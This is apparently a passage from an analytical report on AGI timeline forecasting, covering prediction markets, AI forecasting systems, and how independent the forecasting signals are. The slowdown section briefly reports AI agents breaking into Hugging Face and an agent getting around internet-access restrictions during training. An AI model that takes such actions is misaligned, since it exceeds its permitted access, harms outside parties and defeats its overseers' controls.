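Suppose everyone agrees that the chance is 40%, and the interest rate is 4%. If the contract pays in four years, Yes is worth 34 cents today and No is worth 51. Nobody will pay more than 34 cents for Yes, or buy No while Yes costs less than 49 cents, because No would then cost more than 51. So nobody has a reason to trade when Yes is priced between 34 and 49 cents.

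| Years until payment | Value of Yes | Value of No | Yes prices at which nobody trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 cents | 58 cents | 38 to 42 cents |
| 4 | 34 cents | 51 cents | 34 to 49 cents |
| 10 | 27 cents | 41 cents | 27 to 59 cents |

A buyer and seller can trade only if their probabilities differ enough. The buyer's probability has to be at least 17 percentage points higher than the seller's for a four-year contract, and at least 48 points higher for a ten-year contract. Moderate disagreements about AGI in 2036 would therefore produce no trades.

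In April, Kalshi's contract on an announcement before 2030 traded at 44 cents, with about 3.7 years left to run. On the same assumptions, that price is consistent with traders sharing any probability estimate between 35% and 51%, so a newspaper that reports "a 44% chance" is choosing one number from that range.

Exchanges can reduce the problem by paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began doing so in late 2024, at about 4% a year, and Polymarket has added similar payments on some long-dated markets. If the exchange pays 4% and a trader would otherwise hold cash at 4%, the gap disappears. If the exchange pays 3%, the gap on a four-year contract shrinks from 15 cents to about four. But a trader who could buy shares and expects them to return 8% a year still faces a gap of 14 cents when the exchange pays 4%.

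Traders can also sell before a contract resolves if the price moves in their favor, just as investors who bet on interest rates don't have to wait for AGI. But they need a buyer, and selling early doesn't address the possibility that money will matter much less after AGI, which should make Yes contracts less attractive at any price.

### Thin trading and manipulation

By June 2026, people had traded $78,000 on Polymarket's AGI contract. The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026) reports that by late October, traders had spent $6 million on a single contract about the timing of Anthropic's share sale. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) reports $8.7 million on Kalshi's market about which company would have the best AI at the end of the year. A public leaderboard settles that market, so traders know what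 they are betting on and get their money within months. HR NEWS reports that sports make up more than 85% of Kalshi's trading volume.

In a thin market, the buying price may be well above the selling price. When Octagon AI recorded Kalshi's prices, Yes for an announcement before 2030 cost 48 cents and No cost 57, so buying both would cost $1.05 and pay a guaranteed $1. A trader could therefore buy Yes at 48 cents but sell it at only 43, and the quoted "48%" was the top of that range. For the two earlier deadlines, the pair cost only $1.01. Wide gaps also occur in short-dated markets, such as Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, where one pair of contracts cost $1.06.

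Manipulation is also cheap when there are few trades. Suppose sellers are offering $500 of contracts at each price from 35 to 48 cents. Someone could buy them all for $7,000 and make an early AGI announcement look much more likely. In a busy market, informed traders would profit by selling to the manipulator, which is why attempts to distort election markets often fail. But if those traders think the chance is 40% and have to wait four years without interest, correcting any price up to 49 cents isn't worth their while. The manipulator could hold the headline probability 15 points above the lowest price in the gap unopposed.

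Insider trading is also a concern, because OpenAI employees may know months in advance whether the company plans to use the word AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* argues that insider trading should make prices more accurate, even though it is unfair to other traders. But on these contracts, insiders would mostly have information about the announcement, so readers would still learn little about what the technology can do from a more accurate price.

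Prices in large, short-dated markets can also be wrong. A watchdog group, the Campaign for Accountability, compared the results of 645 primary elections with Kalshi's prices the day before. In competitive races, underdogs won about 30% more often than the prices implied. Interest lost on money tied up in the contracts can't explain this gap, because they pay out the next day. However, the group campaigns on the issue, and nobody else has confirmed its analysis.

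### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now do some of the forecasting and trading. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes products that give a language model search tools and guide it through a long research process. In a test, one company's system read hundreds of sources in five minutes and, for $8, gave a 7% chance that the number of respiratory infections in America would halve by 2040. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Their agreement is encouraging, but all three could be wrong.

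AI systems have had mixed results on settled questions. In Metaculus's comparison, ordinary language models were approaching the accuracy of the site's community by May 2026, but were well behind its professional forecasters. Metaculus had estimated that a specialised research process improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. On that basis, Astral Codex Ten expects the best systems to match the professionals around the start of 2027. In the spring Metaculus Cup, a contest with about 50 questions, humans came first and second and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, the same system was in 40th place, though luck clearly matters a great deal over so few questions.

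Preseen's founder also says that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Nobody has published an audit of that claim, which implies that the money grew almost fivefold every month on average. The founder doesn't expect to repeat it, because his system has already taken the easy profits. AI traders gain mostly by checking hundreds of small markets faster than people can and buying where the price is wrong.

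That should make prices more accurate for events in the next few weeks, but it helps less with AGI contracts. A program has the same reason as a person not to lock up money for four years to correct a small error. It also can't learn from past results, since no AGI contract has settled as Yes. In the test about respiratory infections, the system wrote that halving them in 14 years "without transformative AI acceleration" would be extremely difficult. A forecaster who expected AGI in 2030 would have needed to consider what would happen with that acceleration.

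## How far the signals are independent of one another

In late November 2026, the signals' dates for advanced AI ranged from 2027 to the end of the century. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*) expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Meanwhile, investors were selling AI shares, and Nvidia's share price fell 47.5% in a little over six weeks (Bomey 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

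| Signal | Latest reading | Date | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Growing 5x a year | November 2026 | Arithmetic used to train the largest language models |
| Davidson's compute model with Epoch's later data | Median of 2030 | 2025 | AI able to do all cognitive tasks |
| Time horizon | At least 16 hours at 50% success | May 2026 | Tidy software tasks |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2027 | November 2026 | AI that could replace a company's human researchers |
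| Capex of four technology companies | $720–740 billion for 2026 | October 2026 | Revenue over the next several years |
| Bond yields | Fell around releases that moved AGI forecasts earlier | July 2026 | Growth, risk and demand for safe savings |
| Nvidia's share price | Down 47.5% since 6 October | 20 November 2026 | One company's future profits |
| AI Impacts survey | Medians of 2042 and 2098 | December 2024 | HLMI and FAOL |
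| LEAP experts | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Spring 2026 | AI that beats very good workers in every non-physical job |
| Metaculus | Medians of September 2027 and November 2030 | October 2026 | Four tests for "weakly general" AI; harder tests that include building a model car |
| Kalshi | 44 cents | April 2026 | OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 |

### Lining up the targets

Some of the disagreement arises only because the forecasts are about different events. A chatbot could pass the four tests for weakly general AI in 2027 and still be unable to do an accountant's job in 2045, so the first Metaculus date doesn't contradict the experts' date of 2050. AI could also take over AI research in 2027 without HLMI arriving until 2042, when robots can wire a house. Few people hold both views, though, because AI that does research better than people would probably speed up robotics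 too.

Some of the agreement also disappears because the forecasts are about different events. Kalshi's price and the second Metaculus date both suggest roughly even odds around 2030, but for events that could happen without each other. Kalshi's market depends on OpenAI announcing AGI, while the Metaculus question requires a robot, from any company, that can build model cars.

Two disagreements remain. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. The LEAP target is similar, and the experts' answers imply about a 20% chance of reaching it by 2039. LEAP adds conditions on price and on the panellists' agreement, and the panel answered six months before METR reported on Anthropic. Those differences might explain a gap of a few years, but they can't plausibly explain why Lifland and colleagues give a chance two or three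 times as high for a deadline more than a decade earlier.

The disagreement between the LEAP experts and the AI Impacts survey widens when their targets are aligned. Without the condition that AGI arrives this century, the LEAP experts' median is about 2057. That is 15 years later than the AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI is in most respects a harder target.

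### What agreement is worth

Suppose n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. If σ² is the variance of one forecast's error, the variance of their average's error is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. Averaging m fully independent forecasts would give σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasts that n correlated ones are worth:

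m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Five signals are worth | Typical error of their average, if each is off by ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 independent signals | 4.5 years |
| 0.2 | about 2.8 | 6.0 years |
| 0.8 | about 1.2 | 9.2 years |

Adding signals soon helps very little, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ however large n is. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand signals would be worth at most 1.25 independent ones.

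These values of ρ are illustrative. Nobody has measured the real value, and nobody can until AGI arrives and we can calculate each forecast's error. The correlation also varies between pairs of signals, since some pairs have nearly everything in common and others very little.

In the formula, ρ measures how far the signals share mistakes, which is different from how far they move together. If AI really has improved, good signals should all shift toward earlier dates, and that does no harm. Since we can see the movements but not the mistakes, the best available method is to find out which inputs the signals share.

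### From spending to forecasts and back

Much of the dependence runs in a loop:

capex → compute → benchmark scores and time horizons → forecasts → capital → capex

Capex and compute are almost the same signal at different stages, so citing both mostly counts one development twice. Most of the growth in training compute comes from bigger budgets, and converting this year's capex into chips gives almost as much growth as Epoch measures in chip sales.

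**Compute and capability** are less tightly connected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) seemed to separate them further, because it attributed most of Anthropic's faster progress to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute. But training is not the only use of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers also need chips to test their ideas. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

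software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles a company's research labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by 46%. If the company also doubles its research compute, the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic had a strong incentive to buy more research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and calculates that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below half. This argument is weaker than a count of the chips because it infers Anthropic's purchases from its incentives. If Tadepalli is right, part of the apparent evidence for self-improving AI reflects capital spending that the investment signal already includes.

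**Charts and forecasters** have the best-documented connection. In April the AI Futures Project gave four reasons for moving its dates earlier. Three concerned METR's data: a new set of tasks, newly measured models, and a shorter doubling time, which Kokotajlo cut from 5.5 months to four and Lifland to 4.5. The fourth was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo, who lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. The team said METR's trend, despite its flaws, was the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

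By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to depend less on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they wrote that nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one did. They added coding uplift and revenue as alternatives. But in November the largest single influence on their forecast was again a METR result, this time the report on Anthropic.

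The November update shows how forecasts that seem independent can share a source. Lifland and colleagues made six calculations of when AI will take over AI research, and the central results fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. One calculation extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. Another extends Anthropic's graph of how many research tasks it has automated. The project's full model keeps only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate of the acceleration. Most of the six therefore start from recent evidence about one company, so if that evidence is misleading, they will be wrong together.

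Data from a second company are a better check than a seventh calculation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), OpenAI published research later in November that used a measure similar to METR's and found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. OpenAI also released richer data than Anthropic had allowed METR to publish. Both results can be right, since Anthropic may be further ahead in using AI for research. But a forecast for the whole industry should not rest on data from the faster company alone.

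Forecasts can in turn influence investment. Anthropic wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The statement is both a risk warning and a forecast of rapid progress, addressed to people deciding whether to buy shares. Nobody has measured how much money such statements bring in, and fast-growing revenue explains much of investors' interest without them. The prospectus also didn't protect the share price for long, since Anthropic's shares were well below their $83 offer price within days of the first trades, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

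### Shared people and funders

Several of the signals are connected through Cotra. She wrote the 2020 compute model based on the brain, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used her 2022 dates to calculate how high interest rates should be. She now works at METR, though not on the Anthropic report, and in her post about that report she thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments. In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues call the forecasting methods independent, and they thank Cotra and Kokotajlo for feedback on the review.

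Other people appear more than once. Greenblatt supplied the equation that Tadepalli used and originally defined the AI that Lifland and colleagues expect to automate white-collar work. Todd reviewed expert forecasts for 80,000 Hours, sits on the LEAP panel and publishes his own forecasts.

METR's independence matters most, because so many forecasters use its work. Mother Jones reports that METR takes no money from AI companies, and that none of its employees held shares in Anthropic at the time of the report. But METR depends on the companies for access, and it acknowledged in May that some staff have strong social ties to people who work there. One co-author of the Anthropic report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its policy so that anyone who receives such an offer must step aside.

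The organisations also share a funder. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has made grants to Epoch AI, AI Impacts, the Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus, and has funded AI research at RAND. Cotra wrote her 2020 report at Open Philanthropy.

Shared funding hasn't made the results agree. Epoch's Direct Approach gave a median of 2029 for transformative AI, while the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave a 3.75% chance by 2070. A common funder and a small circle of colleagues are more likely to influence which questions people ask and which data they use. The institute asks its panel about METR's time horizon, for example, and John Crox used Epoch's figures to correct Davidson's compute model. These are sensible choices, but they mean an error in METR's or Epoch's data can affect work that appears independent of them.

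### Five episodes since 2022

If the signals were independent, they should sometimes disagree about the news.

| Episode | Moved towards earlier dates, or rose | Moved towards later dates, or fell |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Metaculus, AI Impacts, most individual forecasters | A few individuals |
| o1 and o3, from September 2024 | Capability index, time horizon, Metaculus, AI Impacts | Kokotajlo |
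| The rest of 2025 | Time horizon, capex, Todd | Metaculus, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Wildeford |
| January to April 2026 | Time horizon, capex plans, Metaculus, every tracked individual who revised | None of the tracked individuals |
| November 2026 | AI Futures Project | AI share prices |

Training compute isn't in the table because it grew at about the same rate throughout. A forecast date based on it changes only when someone revises their estimate of how much compute is needed or how fast algorithms improve.

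The table takes its individual forecasts from FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which tracks 15 forecasters, including Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. FutureSearch included people who had published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same target. It rounded the forecasts to four dates between 2023 and April 2026, which makes the movements look more simultaneous than they were. The 15 forecasters are also not separate sources, since Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen all worked on *AI 2027*.

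In the period around ChatGPT's release, Metaculus forecasts were the first to shift towards earlier dates, in spring 2022. The surveyed researchers' forecasts had followed by October 2023, and spending on chips had taken off by then. The signals moved at very different speeds, but they were all responding to the same few language models. Tamay Besiroglu, who had co-written Epoch's Direct Approach, was an exception, as his own forecast didn't shift earlier with the others.

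OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, had a less uniform effect. The capability index began rising faster, and researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024, the month OpenAI announced o3, forecast HLMI five years earlier than the previous year's sample had. But better benchmark scores evidently don't determine a forecaster's conclusions, since Astral Codex Ten reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 between summer 2024 and April 2025.

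The rest of 2025 is the most useful period for judging how independent the signals are. METR's time horizon rose from one hour in February to more than five in November, or 2.4 doublings in nine months, and the four big technology companies spent 64% more than in 2024. Measured progress was therefore at or above its trend. But among the forecasters FutureSearch tracked, only Todd moved his date earlier during 2025, and several moved theirs later.

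Part of this came from a change in method. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Progress had also been slower than expected. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*, although that scenario had been faster than his own median from the start.

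Between January and April 2026, every tracked forecaster who revised their forecast moved it earlier. FutureSearch connects shifts in forecasts to which company was leading, with forecasters pessimistic when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were prominent and optimistic once Anthropic was.

Forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025, which shows that they don't simply take their dates from METR's chart. This is evidence that they are independent of the chart, but also that they are not independent of one another. People working from separate evidence should quite often move in opposite directions, and in these two periods they rarely did. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are so few forecasters and several of them are colleagues.

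Forecasters and investors received very different news on 5 November 2026. METR published its report on Anthropic, and technology shares had one of their worst days in years. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the fall to votes against data centres two days earlier. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also mentions worries about financing and returns. The main index of chipmakers fell as much as 11.2%. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30% of the data-centre capacity expected in America in 2028.

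The two reactions are compatible. A shortage of data centres in 2028 would come too late to prevent a breakthrough in 2027, but it would matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI in 2040. Share prices seem to respond to information that the technical signals leave out, but they also reflect so many other influences that it is hard to use that information to forecast a date.

### RAND's claim that independent methods converge

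Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all show it. They have a good case. Question wording can bias a survey, a wrong estimate of the compute required can throw off a model, and the cost of tying up money for years can distort a market, but none of these faults would cause the others. The groups of forecasters also differ, since most AI Impacts respondents have no special interest in forecasting, while Metaculus users earn points for accuracy. The surveyed researchers can't have copied METR's time-horizon chart, because they last answered in December 2024, three months before METR published it.

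People in this small community do not always find what they expect. Mowshowitz writes in his post on the Anthropic report that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate of about two times surprised people who might have been suspected of wanting that result.

The timing of recent changes is evidence against independence. Most of the shift in the survey and on Metaculus came between spring 2022 and autumn 2023, and the popularity of language models is the obvious cause of both. Compute-based models forecast earlier dates when analysts replaced their old inputs with Epoch's measurements of the same boom. With three methods, the formula gives the equivalent of 2.1 independent signals at a correlation of 0.2 and 1.2 at 0.8. The changes since 2022 make a correlation near 0.8 more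 plausible for the direction of change, though this is a judgement.

Sarma and colleagues write that compute-based models "increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI". If so, experts' expectations may partly reflect compute models, and so may capital investment, even though Sarma and colleagues list it as a separate predictive input. They also say that forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and they recommend bringing in outsiders who could challenge its shared assumptions.

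The movement was also less consistent than they suggest. They acknowledge that individuals occasionally move to later dates, but in 2025, while they were writing, Metaculus and most of the forecasters who revised their estimates moved later.

The methods also don't converge on a date. The AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the updated compute models agree most closely, but they share much of their data and many of their readers. Bond yields have the least in common with the rest, and they don't clearly support an early date. The common shift is good evidence that AI improved faster than most people expected, but much weaker evidence about how far AI still has to go.

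### A deliberate slowdown

Many of the forecast dates assume that AI development will continue without a major interruption. Lifland and colleagues exclude a substantial deliberate slowdown, the AI Impacts question on HLMI excludes major disruption to science, and extending a trend in compute or time horizons assumes that companies will continue much as before. Sarma and colleagues say that their analysis largely assumes continued investment and scaling.

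Averaging forecasts can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. Suppose three forecasters each give AGI a 50% chance by 2030 if nobody slows down, and there is a 30% chance of a halt long enough to rule that out. Their overall forecast should be 35%. If all three ignore the possibility of a halt and report 50%, their average will be 15 points too high, and comparing their answers won't reveal the error.

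Events in the summer of 2026 provided a small test of how independent the signals are. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare its latest models for release. It did so after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models.

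The pauses had little visible effect on the signals. Between July and late October, the Metaculus date for general AI moved about two years earlier. In October the four technology companies still expected to spend more than $700 billion this year. Other signals could not show an effect, because the last LEAP answers on AGI are from spring and METR published no new time horizons.

By late November OpenAI was releasing models again, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentions two new ones, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. OpenAI may have trained them partly before the pause, so we can't infer from their release when training restarted, but the restrictions were no longer keeping new products from customers. People who ignored the pauses were therefore right about their immediate effect. Stopping one company for a few weeks delays AI by a few weeks at most, and by less if its competitors continue.

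A longer and wider halt is possible. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. Forecasts on Metaculus and Kalshi should include the chance that such a plan succeeds, because their questions don't exclude that case. Part of the gap between the Metaculus date and the AI Futures Project's may therefore reflect the politics of a slowdown, though neither source gives a separate figure for it.

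Forecasts can also help cause the slowdown that they leave out. Lifland and colleagues followed their new dates with a call for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. If governments listen, AI won't take over AI research in 2027, and the forecast will have failed because people believed it. Nobody could then score it fairly, since it applied only to a world without a pause. The same forecast could also lead a company or government to speed up if it fears a rival will automate AI research first.

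Measurements can change behaviour in a similar way. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and proposed using perplexity to control the pace of development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it follows directly from the error in a scaling law. It would be a useful signal for outsiders. But if a limit on perplexity restricted what companies could build, they would have a reason to make progress in ways perplexity doesn't capture, and its past trends would become a worse guide to AI's abilities.

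### A change in how AI is built

The signals also depend on the same technology, language models. Every time horizon in METR's series comes from a language model, the data centres use chips suited to these models, and the experts of 2026 formed their views while watching them improve. A sudden change of method could make all of these signals misleading at once, with forecasts either too early or too late.

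The reasoning models of 2024 were a mild example of a change that the signals missed or showed late. Counts of training compute showed nothing unusual when the models appeared. METR's time horizon measure reflected the change only after METR had tested them, and the tracked forecasters took until 2026 to agree that progress was faster. A more radical change might leave less time to notice it.

If the new method needed far less compute, the financial signals could even mislead forecasters, because capex and share prices might fall while progress sped up. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that had apparently been cheap to train. Investors feared lower demand for chips, although cheaper training would, if anything, bring AGI closer.

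The change could also be a breakthrough that current methods need but don't get. About half of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. If they are right, compute, capex and time horizons could all keep growing for years without producing AGI, and forecasters who rely on them would keep giving dates that are too early. None of these trends shows when someone will have the missing idea. Only people's judgements could reflect that, and the people making them have mostly been looking at the same trends.
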